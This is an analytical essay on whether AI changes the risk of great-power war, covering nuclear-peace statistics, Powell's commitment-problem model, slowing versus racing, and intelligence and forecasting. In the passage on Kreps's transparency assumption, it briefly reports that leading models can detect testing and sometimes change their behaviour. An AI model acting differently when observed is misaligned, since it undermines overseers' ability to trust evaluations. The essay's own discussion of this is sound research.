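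Metaculus has a real example involving the same American missile. A user called will_aldred paired two forecasts of a war between the United States and China before 2035. In a snapshot from late 2024, only six forecasters had taken part, and they put the chance of war at 10% if a condition about the missile came true and 4% if it did not. The condition appears to come from Metaculus' *Will the U.S. reinstate its nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile program before 2030?* (2024), which concerns restarting the programme and does not require the navy to deploy the missile.

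The missile's presence at sea could hardly cause a war before 2035, because Nelson and Kvaratskhelia expect it to enter service in the mid-2030s at best. Restarting the programme might provoke China years earlier, which could explain some or all of the gap between 10% and 4%. The forecasters may also have thought that the United States would restart it only if relations with China were already getting worse. Fear of China did play a part in 2023, when Congress ordered the Pentagon to resume work after a bipartisan commission had warned that the country now faced two nuclear rivals.

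The condition came true, so Metaculus annulled the 4% forecast for the case in which it did not, and nobody can ever check that forecast. The same would happen to one half of any paired forecast about fast and slow AI.

The overall chance of war is a weighted average of the two conditional chances, so it must lie between them, which allows a partial check on the forecasts. Forecasters gave the missile condition a 90% chance, which implies an overall risk of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 4% = 9.4%. In a second pair of questions by will_aldred (2024), about whether the United States would threaten to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, 22 forecasters gave a 5% chance of war in either case. But on the unconditional question, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021), 575 forecasters put the chance at 15% in November 2025. Different dates may explain some of the gap,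 but different people also answered each question. Disagreement between groups of forecasters could easily hide an effect of a few points, or make one appear where none exists.

### Have nuclear weapons made war less likely?

Researchers can also study past events instead of asking forecasters, but AI's military record is short. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and researchers can compare countries with and without them, but they still disagree about whether these weapons have reduced the risk of war.

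Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, analysed pairs of countries year by year and found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both had nuclear weapons, but that war was more likely when only one did. Two nuclear-armed countries also took more risks in minor disputes with each other. This fits the stability-instability paradox, the theory that states confident of avoiding nuclear war feel freer to fight on a smaller scale.

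One study estimated that two nuclear powers were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question with methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference in the risk of war. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, attributed the earlier result to a computational error.

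The estimates are so fragile because wars are rare and the data include few observations of nuclear pairs. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) reports that Rauchhaus's data contain 805 yearly observations of pairs with two nuclear powers, with no wars between them. The other 454,814 observations include 62 wars, or about one per 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, 805 pair-years would produce only 0.11 wars on average. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no war, assuming each year were an independent draw.

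Nuclear powers may be more quarrelsome than most countries, so perhaps they would have fought more often without the bomb. But even if their rate of war without it were ten times the usual rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of no war in 805 pair-years. Bell and Miller's result is therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons have no effect. With so few observations, it would be hard to get a statistically significant result even if nuclear weapons prevented every war.

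Having no wars in one group also causes a problem that statisticians call separation. Researchers usually study yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which looks for the effect that best fits the data. When one group has no wars, a larger protective effect always fits slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite. Software that stops searching at a finite value can report an implausibly large effect.

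A common correction, Firth's method, keeps the estimate finite. In this simple case, it amounts to adding half an observation to each of the table's four cells (war or no war, for pairs of nuclear powers and for all other pairs). Nuclear pairs then have 0.5 wars in 806 pair-years, and all other pairs have 62.5 wars in 454,815. The estimated war rate for nuclear pairs is therefore about four and a half times the rate for other pairs (Beiser-McGrath, using rounded rates, gets six times). The correction makes nuclear weapons appear to cause war, even though the record contains no wars between nuclear powers.

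Beiser-McGrath prefers a method that starts by assuming that effects in either direction are equally likely. Its best estimate still follows the direction the data favour, so here it would be that nuclear weapons reduce war, but the method cannot supply information that the data lack. Beiser-McGrath applied both methods to about 370,000 yearly observations of economic sanctions and war, in which no pair of countries had new sanctions and war in the same year. Firth's method still found that new sanctions significantly raised the risk of war, while the preferred method's result looked much like its starting assumption.

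A single disputed case could also change the result. India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons, and *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) notes that it passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Counting it would give one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the rate for other pairs. *Survivability Not Superiority* describes a similarly fragile result in research on nuclear crises. An earlier study had found that the side with the larger arsenal tends to win them, but the finding was no longer statistically significant after the paper corrected the uncertainty calculation, even with every case classified as before.

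### Which countries make a fair comparison?

More data would not fix a wrong comparison. Bailo and Goldsmith object to studies that compare nuclear rivals with every other pair of countries. Most pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, would have no reason to fight whether or not they both had nuclear weapons. Including them makes a world without nuclear weapons look too peaceful, so the weapons look more dangerous than they are. On their conflict scale from 0 to 6, pairs with two nuclear powers averaged 0.25 between 1954 and 2010, and pairs with none averaged 0.01. Much of that gap could exist because countries with dangerous enemies are more likely to want nuclear weapons. But 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict at all, and some of these, such as Britain and France, are allies whose peace has little to do with deterring each other.

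Bailo and Goldsmith instead use synthetic control. For each nuclear rivalry, they weight other pairs of countries so that their combined history of conflict resembles the real pair's. They use this combination to estimate what would have happened if the second country had not acquired nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, the combination is 56.5% Egypt and Israel and 32.4% Greece and Turkey, with two Latin American pairs making up the rest.

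After Pakistan became a nuclear power in 1990, its conflict with India rose well above the level in the mixture. China and India had about as much conflict after 1988 as their mixture did, while North Korea and the United States had less after 2006, though that comparison uses only four years of data. Of the three rivalries, only India and Pakistan's fits the stability-instability paradox, and it helped make the theory popular. Part of its increase may come from the scale, which gives the same top score for deaths to any war that kills at least 1,000 people. The 1971 war therefore gets the same score for deaths as the less deadly Kargil war. The five-year average is higher around 1999 than around 1971 because the preceding years were more violent.

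The method Bailo and Goldsmith used needs a sufficient record from before both sides had nuclear weapons. That record was too limited for the United States and the Soviet Union, the United States and China, and China and the Soviet Union, so they could not apply the method to these great-power rivalries of the Cold War.

### Fewer disputes, or fewer wars?

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Bell and Miller found no significant effect on war, but they did find more low-level conflict in pairs with one nuclear power. They suggested that countries expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh, 2023) challenges the finding on low-level conflict because it relies on data from all pairs of countries and on pooled regressions, which treat very different pairs as comparable after adjusting for a few measured differences.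 Using other ways of handling those differences, Suh found no robust evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive. Suh did find a robust deterrent effect, with nuclear powers less likely to be the target of military disputes.

This still does not show that nuclear weapons prevent war. Most of the disputes in Suh's study, which include threats and displays of force, never become wars. The finding also concerns only the country that has the weapons, and an aggressor deterred from attacking that country may attack another. In *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, a blog post on the research, Suh suggests that a nuclear threat may be more believable when a country is defending its own territory than when it is trying to take someone else's. That would explain why the weapons protect their owners without making them more aggressive.

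Conflict can also change form. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, such as supporting opposite sides in someone else's war. After adding a measure of it, they found that pairs with two nuclear powers were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Nuclear weapons could therefore prevent direct wars between great powers while adding to the fighting elsewhere. The finding could also arise partly because the United States and the Soviet Union were global rivals with money to spend on allies, and would have competed in this way without the bomb.

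### What carries over to AI

The comparison problem is worse for AI, because every great power has it, whereas some rivals never acquired nuclear weapons. Reconnaissance satellites present the same difficulty, since both superpowers had them by the early 1960s. It is also hard to date when a country acquires AI, because armed forces adopt it one system at a time, often in secret, and there is no equivalent of a first nuclear test. Even nuclear dates are open to argument. North Korea declared itself a nuclear power in 2005, tested a small device in 2006 and gave convincing evidence of a warhead for its missiles only in 2013.

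Nuclear rivalries also show how a simple correlation could mislead. Countries that expect a war have more reason to buy military AI, so the heaviest users may fight more often even if AI has no effect or prevents some of their wars. Comparing the United States and China with two friendly countries that use little military AI would confuse the effect of AI with the effect of rivalry. Comparing India and Pakistan with Tanzania and Turkey to judge the effect of nuclear weapons has the same problem.

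Waiting for more evidence would take too long. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to have left the historical rate of great-power war unchanged, at about 2% a year, or to have doubled it to 4%. The chance of ten years of peace is 82% in the first case and 66% in the second. After a peaceful decade, this person should still think there is a 45% chance that AI has doubled the risk. A war during the decade would raise that figure only to about 65%, and that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

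Researchers can learn faster from events that happen more often than great-power war, such as military disputes, false alarms and officers' decisions in exercises. These events can show whether AI changes a particular step on the way to war, but its effect on war itself also depends on the other steps. The nuclear studies give reasons for caution in inferring that effect. A country may face fewer disputes without being less likely to fight a war, and rivals who avoid fighting each other may fight through proxies instead. Any estimate of AI's net effect will therefore have to combine these measurements with judgement about how often each step leads to war.

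## Would slower AI mean a lower risk of war?

Governments may be able to influence how fast AI advances. The main reason to think rapid advances are dangerous is the commitment problem, in which a state that expects a rival to become much stronger soon may prefer to fight now.

### How fast is too fast?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition under which this kind of war follows. Let W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> be what war is worth today to a rising state A and a declining state B, as shares of the prize's total value over time. W′<sub>A</sub> is what war will be worth to A next year, and δ is how much both states value next year relative to this one. They fight if

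δW′<sub>A</sub> − W<sub>A</sub> > 1 − (W<sub>A</sub> + W<sub>B</sub>)

The left side measures how fast A's power is growing, and the right side measures what the two states save by avoiding war. War follows when A's power grows by more than those savings can offset.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, A would win with probability 0.3 this year, and δ is 0.9. War is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to A and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to B, so peace saves 0.2. If A's chance of winning jumps to 0.8 next year, war will then be worth 0.64 to A. The left side is 0.9 × 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.34, which is more than 0.2, so B attacks. A could offer B the whole prize this year, but from next year A can get 0.64 by force and will not settle for less. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.42 to B, which is less than the 0.56 B expects from war.

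Now suppose the same shift takes several years. A can let B have the whole prize until the shift is complete, so a longer shift makes peace worth more to B.

| Years the shift takes | Most that peace can be worth to B | Value to B of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | War |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.56 | War |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | War |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Peace possible |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | Peace possible |

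B attacks in the three-year case even though no single year's shift is large enough to meet Powell's condition. B can see that A will keep growing stronger and that A has no reason to accept a poor deal in the meantime. Krainin (2015) showed more generally that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay.

How much a slowdown helps also depends on how patient the states are. If they value next year at 95% of this one instead of 90%, peace is possible only if the shift takes at least eight years, because a few years of concessions matter less compared with the long future that follows. Slowing AI by two or three years might therefore do little to reassure a patient government, unless B used the time to catch up and the eventual shift was smaller.

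### Would a nuclear power attack to stop a rival's AI?

Nuclear weapons weaken the motive for preventive war by making war so destructive. If war would destroy more than half of the prize, no shift in A's chance of winning, however sudden, can satisfy Powell's condition. Even certain victory now would leave B with less than half of the prize. A could never get more than half by force later, so peace can always leave B with more than victory would. The main exception is an advance that would let A destroy B's nuclear forces without suffering much damage itself, since A could then demand almost everything. Fearon doubts that AI will make such a strike reliable, but B's leaders may be less sure that it won't.

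Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack to stop the other's AI programme. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack.

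These obstacles make a deliberate preventive war unlikely, but they could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate, and they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962. War could also start over Taiwan, an existing dispute in which a government that feared falling behind in AI might take more risks. A promise not to exploit a lead might help even if the rival only partly believed it. *Demonstrating Restraint* finds such promises most useful when the rival is worried but still uncertain.

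### Kreps's case against a long wait

If the years before AGI are the most dangerous, as Kreps argues, a long wait could be worse than a short one. Her argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. The dilemma is worse when states cannot see what their rivals have or tell what they intend. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962 and had repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters. A longer wait for AGI therefore gives governments more chances to misjudge one another. She thinks AGI itself, by contrast, could help rivals reach similar forecasts of how a crisis would develop.

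Her argument depends on how far away AGI is. Writing in 2025, she assumed it would arrive in 15 to 30 years, between 2040 and 2055, so faster progress could remove a decade or more of uncertainty. Those dates now look late. By late 2026, AI had proved long-open mathematical conjectures and was writing much of the code at leading laboratories. Rendall and colleagues report that many people expect AGI within a decade. If AGI is four years away, even a large acceleration can remove only two or three years of uncertainty, which is a much weaker reason to hurry. A long slowdown could still add many years, so her argument is now more persuasive against slowing down than for speeding up.

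Kreps also assumes moderate transparency. Governments would not see a rival's code, but they could follow its progress through published test results, the scale of its training runs and its use of computing power. Some of this is still possible because large data centres are hard to hide, but they are better evidence of a rival's effort than of its ability. Test results have also become harder to trust. Rendall and colleagues note that existing tests are imprecise, and that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

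A race could make this worse by giving the leader a reason to hide its progress. Kreps argues for development that is both fast and visible, but she admits that a state hoping for a temporary advantage might prefer secrecy. If speed makes development less visible, the period of uncertainty will be shorter, but each year of it will be more dangerous.

AGI's arrival also would not necessarily end the uncertainty. A few researchers already say AGI is here, while others think it is years away. Governments that cannot agree on whether a rival has AGI will not stop worrying on any particular date. Even if they agreed, they might know little about what it could do in a war.

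### Brundage's case against speed

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in the same collection as Kreps that fast, competitive development leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax some safeguards if competitors did so. Companies had sometimes held models back for months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Better procedures may partly explain that change, but Brundage thinks competition does too, because companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

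He expects similar pressure on armed forces. One possible result is a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Another is that a state attacks a rival that seems close to gaining an intolerable advantage in AI. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and to open channels of communication, but Brundage fears AI could change the military balance within weeks or months.

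Brundage predicted that AI would be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, and that it would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The first date was somewhat too early and the second has not arrived, but progress up to late 2026 fits his timetable much better than Kreps's. That supports his view that governments have little time to prepare, but it does not show that faster progress leads to war.

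Brundage's best evidence concerns companies, which can withdraw a faulty chatbot after releasing it. Armed forces may be more careful with weapons. He acknowledges that slow procurement and a strong preference for human control could delay military adoption, but he expects competition to weaken this caution. Some of the crises he fears, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, would not be great-power wars, though they could help start one.

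Slower progress would not necessarily stop the corner-cutting. Much of the temptation comes from rivals being closely matched, and that would not change if everyone slowed down equally. A slowdown would, however, allow more time to test systems, agree on safety standards and set up crisis communications. If governments did not use the time this way, they would get little of the benefit that Brundage wants.

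Poor security complicates his argument further. He cites RAND research that leading AI companies are years away from being able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, and concludes that other countries will not be far behind the United States. Theft could give reckless actors dangerous models, but it would also reduce the shift in power that makes preventive war attractive. A slowdown that gave the leading country time to secure its laboratories could therefore make accidents less likely while giving its rivals more reason to fear its lead.

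### How racing differs from the expected pace

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would carry three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of the resulting AI. Only the danger of war counts directly towards the risk estimated here. They argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and make the balance of power harder to judge. Two states could then each enter a war expecting to win.

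They also give reasons why advanced AI might reduce war, including economic growth, better monitoring of arms control and fewer human errors of judgement. They conclude that AI's overall effect on international relations is very hard to predict. Their case against racing is stronger than that uncertainty might suggest, because it requires only that a deliberate rush be more dangerous than the pace that would otherwise occur, not that AI as a whole make war more likely.

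In their view, China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. Its public behaviour is only moderate evidence of this, because outsiders have limited knowledge of its military programmes. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. But they worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. If they are right, the two countries might be able to avoid a race without slowing from their present pace.

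The opposing argument is that the United States should race to gain a lead, then use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who hoped that a strong American position would also make an international safety regime possible. They object that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that a government set on dominance might never use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead large enough to allow time for safety work but not so alarming that it provokes a war, and it is hard to know in advance whether such a lead exists.

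### A ten-year example

We can combine the arguments about duration and speed in one calculation, using invented figures. Suppose a slow transition to AGI takes ten years and carries a 2% risk of great-power war each year. The chance of at least one war is then 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> = 18.3%.

A fast transition takes three years but carries a 5% risk in each of them. If the risk then falls to 1% a year for the remaining seven, the ten-year total is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> × 0.99<sup>7</sup> = 20.1%. If it falls to 0.5%, the total is 17.2%. The first total is 1.8 percentage points higher than the slow transition's, and the second is 1.1 points lower. The two paths are equally dangerous if the later risk is about 0.7% a year.

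Whether slower AI raises or lowers the risk of war therefore depends on a difference of half a percentage point in the yearly risk after the transition, and nobody can estimate that risk so precisely. Someone who agrees with Kreps that AGI would help governments understand each other might choose the lower figure, while someone who expects AGI to leave behind hastily built weapons and a resentful loser might choose the higher one, or a figure above 2%.

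The result also depends on whether a slowdown reduces the yearly risk enough to offset the extra years of exposure. If governments used those years to cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1.5%, the slow path would have a total risk of 14.0%, lower than either version of the fast one. But if the slow transition lasted twenty years at 2%, the chance of war would be 33.2%, compared with 27.7% for the fast path over the same twenty years, even if the fast path's later yearly risk were 1%.

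Uncertainty about how rapid AI progress would affect the risk of war is itself a reason for caution. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers the possibility that a period of very rapid progress is as likely to cut the risk of all-out war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. A risk of 1% a year would then have an equal chance of becoming 0.1% or 10%, which averages to about 5%. The average rises because a low risk can increase by many more percentage points than it can decrease.

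### Slowing down together or alone

The slow path in the example assumes that progress slows everywhere. Suppose A would reach AGI in 2030 and B in 2031. If both take three years longer, A still leads by one year. If only A slows down, B gets there two years before A, and A becomes the state that fears waiting. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that domestic rules on the pace of AI can raise global risk in this way, by exposing the country that adopts them to foreign progress.

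A smaller unilateral slowdown could instead lower the risk of war. If A delayed by only one year, the two countries would reach AGI together, and neither would have to fear a period of the other's dominance. But A would have to judge B's progress accurately, and such a close race could increase the temptation to cut corners. Whether a unilateral slowdown helps depends on which country slows down, how large the lead is and whether the rival slows down too.

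A joint slowdown would not require any country to deliberately give up its lead, and Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. But according to *The Closing Window* (2026), an international agreement would probably need a credible threat against violators, which in extreme cases might mean using military force to disrupt their AI development. A slowdown could therefore lead to wars over suspected cheating. Once fighting began, both sides might also see more advanced AI as a way to win, and the slowdown would collapse.

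A temporary pause also becomes easier to undermine the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a plan in which the United States and China would stop advancing their leading models in 2035 and resume in 2040. The supply of computing power would keep growing in the meantime, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen models in less and less time. For example, if the project's computing power doubled every year, work that would have taken 24 months at the start of the pause would take about six months two years later.

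The same growth could make progress very rapid when the pause ended, even if nobody had cheated. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* therefore argues that a lasting slowdown would probably help but that a temporary pause would be riskier, unless governments used it to reach a common understanding of the danger. In Powell's terms, a pause could cause the sudden shift in power it was meant to prevent if five years of delayed progress then took place in one.

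A government that cannot control the pace of AI can still try to limit how much power shifts. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. If B's preparations in the one-year example held A's chance of winning next year to 0.6 instead of 0.8, peace would be worth up to 0.57 to B. That is just above the 0.56 B expects from war, so a settlement would be possible without a slowdown.

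## Can better intelligence and prediction prevent wars?

Private information can cause a war when each side thinks its own chances are better than the other side believes. Suppose state A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, state B puts A's chance at 0.4, and war would cost each of them a tenth of the prize. A will demand at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the prize, and B will concede at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so no peaceful split satisfies both. If better intelligence lowers A's estimate to 0.65 and raises B's to 0.55, A will accept as little as 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65, so both would prefer any split in that range to war.

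The two states still disagree, but the gap between their estimates is now smaller than their combined costs of war of 0.2. Better intelligence prevents a war only if it narrows the gap from above 0.2 to below it. Narrowing it from 0.4 to 0.25 would still leave no room for a deal, and narrowing it from 0.15 to 0.05 would only widen the existing range of deals that both sides prefer to war. The estimates also don't have to be right. If A's real chance of winning is 0.5 but both sides believe it is 0.7, B will give away more than it needed to, but there will be no war.

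AI could narrow the gap by sorting through more satellite images, intercepted messages and shipping records than human analysts can, and by improving forecasts of how a war would go. But a world without machine learning would still have satellites and analysts, so AI's contribution is only what it adds to them.

Better intelligence can also prevent wars by making surprise attacks harder. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, war had a cost of 0.1, and the bargaining range disappeared when A's chance of winning was 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.5 if B did. If each side could see an attack coming and prepare for it, those chances might be 0.62 and 0.58. A would then need at least 0.52 and B would concede up to 0.68, so there would again be a range of settlements both sides preferred to war.

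### What spy satellites changed

In February 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles able to reach the United States as early as 1961. That August an American Corona satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory, and a month later the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25. By 1962 American analysts had found only six. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that such photographs ended serious discussion in Washington of attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. They also helped during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Clouds hid Cuba, but pictures of Eastern Europe suggested that the Soviet Union's allies were not preparing for a major war.

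An earlier discovery had done less to calm American fears. In the 1950s, U-2 spy planes showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force believed. Because the flights violated Soviet airspace, President Eisenhower could not reveal the source of this evidence, and Congress dismissed it and kept defence budgets high.

The account of Corona relies mostly on American records, because Russia still keeps most of its records on Soviet satellites secret. The photographs could also have made an attack more tempting, since six missiles are much easier to destroy than 200.

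In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied whether reconnaissance satellites were linked to fewer high-casualty military disputes between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they report that countries with satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack even after allowing for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

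An attacker's satellites can also reduce conflict, even though they help it find targets. Early and Gartzke argue that this is because satellites, unlike most spies, keep working when everyone knows about them. The rival knows that a state that can see its army has an advantage, and can take this into account when bargaining. Each side also has less reason to strike first out of fear, because it can see that the other is not about to attack.

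These results are only weak evidence about great-power war. Countries do not acquire satellites at random. Early owners included the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and Israel. All were nuclear powers, though Israel has never admitted it, so other countries had reasons besides satellites not to attack them. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each had nuclear weapons before they had satellites, so there was never a time when two of them had satellites but not nuclear weapons. For these rivals, no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of satellites from the effect of nuclear weapons.

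Russia's invasion of Ukraine also shows a limit to what satellites can do. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could not hide its build-up. They suggested that, without surprise, Russia would need an invasion so large that President Putin might hesitate. They added that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. Russia invaded the following month. Later, in 360info, they argued that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as security cameras do not stop every burglar.

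That is a fair reply, since one war cannot refute a claim about probabilities. But in this case the missing information was about Putin's intentions, not the number of tanks. People looking at the same photographs disagreed about whether he was bluffing, and Russian officials used the visible threat of an attack to make demands of NATO.

Uncertainty about resolve matters even more between nuclear powers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win the auction even with a weaker army. To predict the result, a government must know how much risk its rival will accept. AI might find clues in budgets, speeches and intercepted conversations,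 but a leader's willingness to take risks cannot be seen in a photograph of a harbour, and even the leader may not know how much risk they would accept.

### Can states stay hard to read?

States can also respond to better intelligence by creating new uncertainty. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, modelled two states that start with no secrets from each other, choose how much to spend on their armed forces and then bargain. They found that each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

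Suppose B was sure that A would build a large army, and so always made large concessions. A could then save money by secretly building a smaller army and still receive the concessions. Once B suspected this, it would offer less, and A would again have a reason to build a large army. A's choice therefore becomes unpredictable, and B will sometimes offer too little when A's army is large. Meirowitz and Sartori argue that this helps explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

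If they are right, AI will remove some uncertainty only for a time. An army that can no longer hide its tanks might put more effort into software, cyberattacks or electronic warfare, where its strength would be harder for a rival to judge. AI could also automate deception by generating false radio traffic, placing decoys where they would be most convincing, or filling a rival's databases with forged documents. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) acknowledges that early image-recognition systems were easy to fool, but expects AI to get better at finding faint patterns as it trains on more data. Specialists disagree about whether AI will help deceivers as much as observers.

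Between two great powers with similar AI, better detection and better deception could largely cancel out, leaving the risk of war much the same. A weak state would have less to spend on deception, so a great power might learn much more about the weak state than the weak state learned about it. Better prediction might therefore change the risk of war between strong and weak states. The risk between great powers might also change if they didn't keep pace with each other. If one side's detection suddenly improved, the other might need years to adapt.

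Secrecy about future strength can be as dangerous as secrecy about present strength. Debs and Monteiro (2013) show in *Known Unknowns* that if a state can see its rival starting to build up its forces, it can keep the peace by threatening to attack unless the rival stops. If the build-up is hard to detect, the rival may try to finish it in secret, and the first state may attack on suspicion alone. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows the harm such suspicion can do, since it was justified by weapons that inspectors never found.

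This result implies that AI could prevent attacks based on false suspicions by revealing hidden factories or test sites. But the most important military build-up of the coming years may be in AI itself, which is hard to observe from outside. Visibility would also do less to discourage a great power's build-up than a weaker state's, because the threat of attack is less believable against a nuclear power.

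### Comparing forecasts with a rival

Kreps proposes using advanced AI to bring rivals' expectations closer together. Governments and companies would build their own systems for simulating crises but agree on common ways to test them, state their assumptions and present their results. A simulation might estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade or the chance that a proxy war would spread. Participation would be voluntary, and nobody would have to hand over secret software. She thinks a single system run by the United Nations would be politically and technically unrealistic.

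Suppose the United States and China both simulated a blockade of Taiwan. The American system gives a 40% chance of fighting between the two navies, and the Chinese system gives 5%. If the governments compared these results before a crisis, they could find out which assumptions caused the difference. Perhaps Chinese planners expected American ships to turn back, while American planners expected them to keep going. Learning this could stop China from starting a blockade in the mistaken belief that it would be safe.

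But governments would still have the same reasons to mislead each other. The United States would gain from a simulation that made it look more willing to fight, so China would discount an American forecast just as it would discount a speech. The most useful inputs, such as war plans and each navy's real readiness, are also the ones both sides would most want to keep secret. Kreps admits that a government that shares its results could be at a disadvantage if its rival does not. She gives the example of China keeping its simulations secret to understand crises better than its opponents or to deceive them.

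Agreement between AI systems could be dangerous. AI systems tend to give similar answers, which Kreps regards as an advantage because it would bring countries' expectations closer together. In Fearon's bargaining model, a shared mistake about who is stronger does not make war more likely. But if each country's system wrongly predicted that the other country would back down after a small attack, the shared mistake could start a war. Kreps also warns that leaders might treat AI results as neutral truth, and that facts invented by an AI could pass from one step of a decision to the next.

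Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could forecast the outbreak of war well, because it depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. For example, if a general privately flips a coin to choose a line of attack, nobody can predict the choice before the order goes out. AI might still estimate probabilities better, but there is no real data on wars between nuclear powers to test those estimates against. Governments could therefore find it hard to tell whether a forecast was an improvement or badly misleading.

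Governments could at least test forecasting systems on events more frequent than wars, such as troop movements and responses to sanctions, and distrust any system that repeatedly failed. Horowitz expects people to overrate new military technology at first and sometimes to underrate it later, once it has improved. An unproven forecasting system could therefore be most dangerous when it is new, if each side's system led that side to expect victory.

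Forecasts may be more useful when they show a government its own likely losses. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) distinguishes this private self-assessment from the usual argument for revealing information to an opponent, and notes that systematic estimates of the economic costs of conflict are increasingly available. In Fearon's model, if A discovers that its losses from war would equal 0.2 of the prize instead of 0.1, it will accept a share that is smaller by 0.1, without having to trust anything B says. Such a forecast could also make war more likely if it showed that A's losses would be smaller than A had feared.

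### Finding the missiles that are meant to stay hidden

The technology that reveals an army massing at a border can also reveal nuclear weapons that must stay hidden to deter an attack. Reconnaissance has long been used for both. The historian Aaron Bateman used declassified documents to show how reconnaissance technology helped the United States adopt more flexible conventional and nuclear targeting late in the Cold War, according to the Space Policy Institute's summary of his research (2024).

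The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017) that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. States can protect these forces by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, or having so many that some will survive. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened Soviet silo, and by 2017 the figure was about 90%. Hiding therefore matters more, but radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have made it harder. American forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Lieber and Press think those forces would do better now.

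AI adds to the danger by picking out a vehicle or submarine from huge amounts of sensor data. Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers while software combines information from many sources almost immediately. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through.

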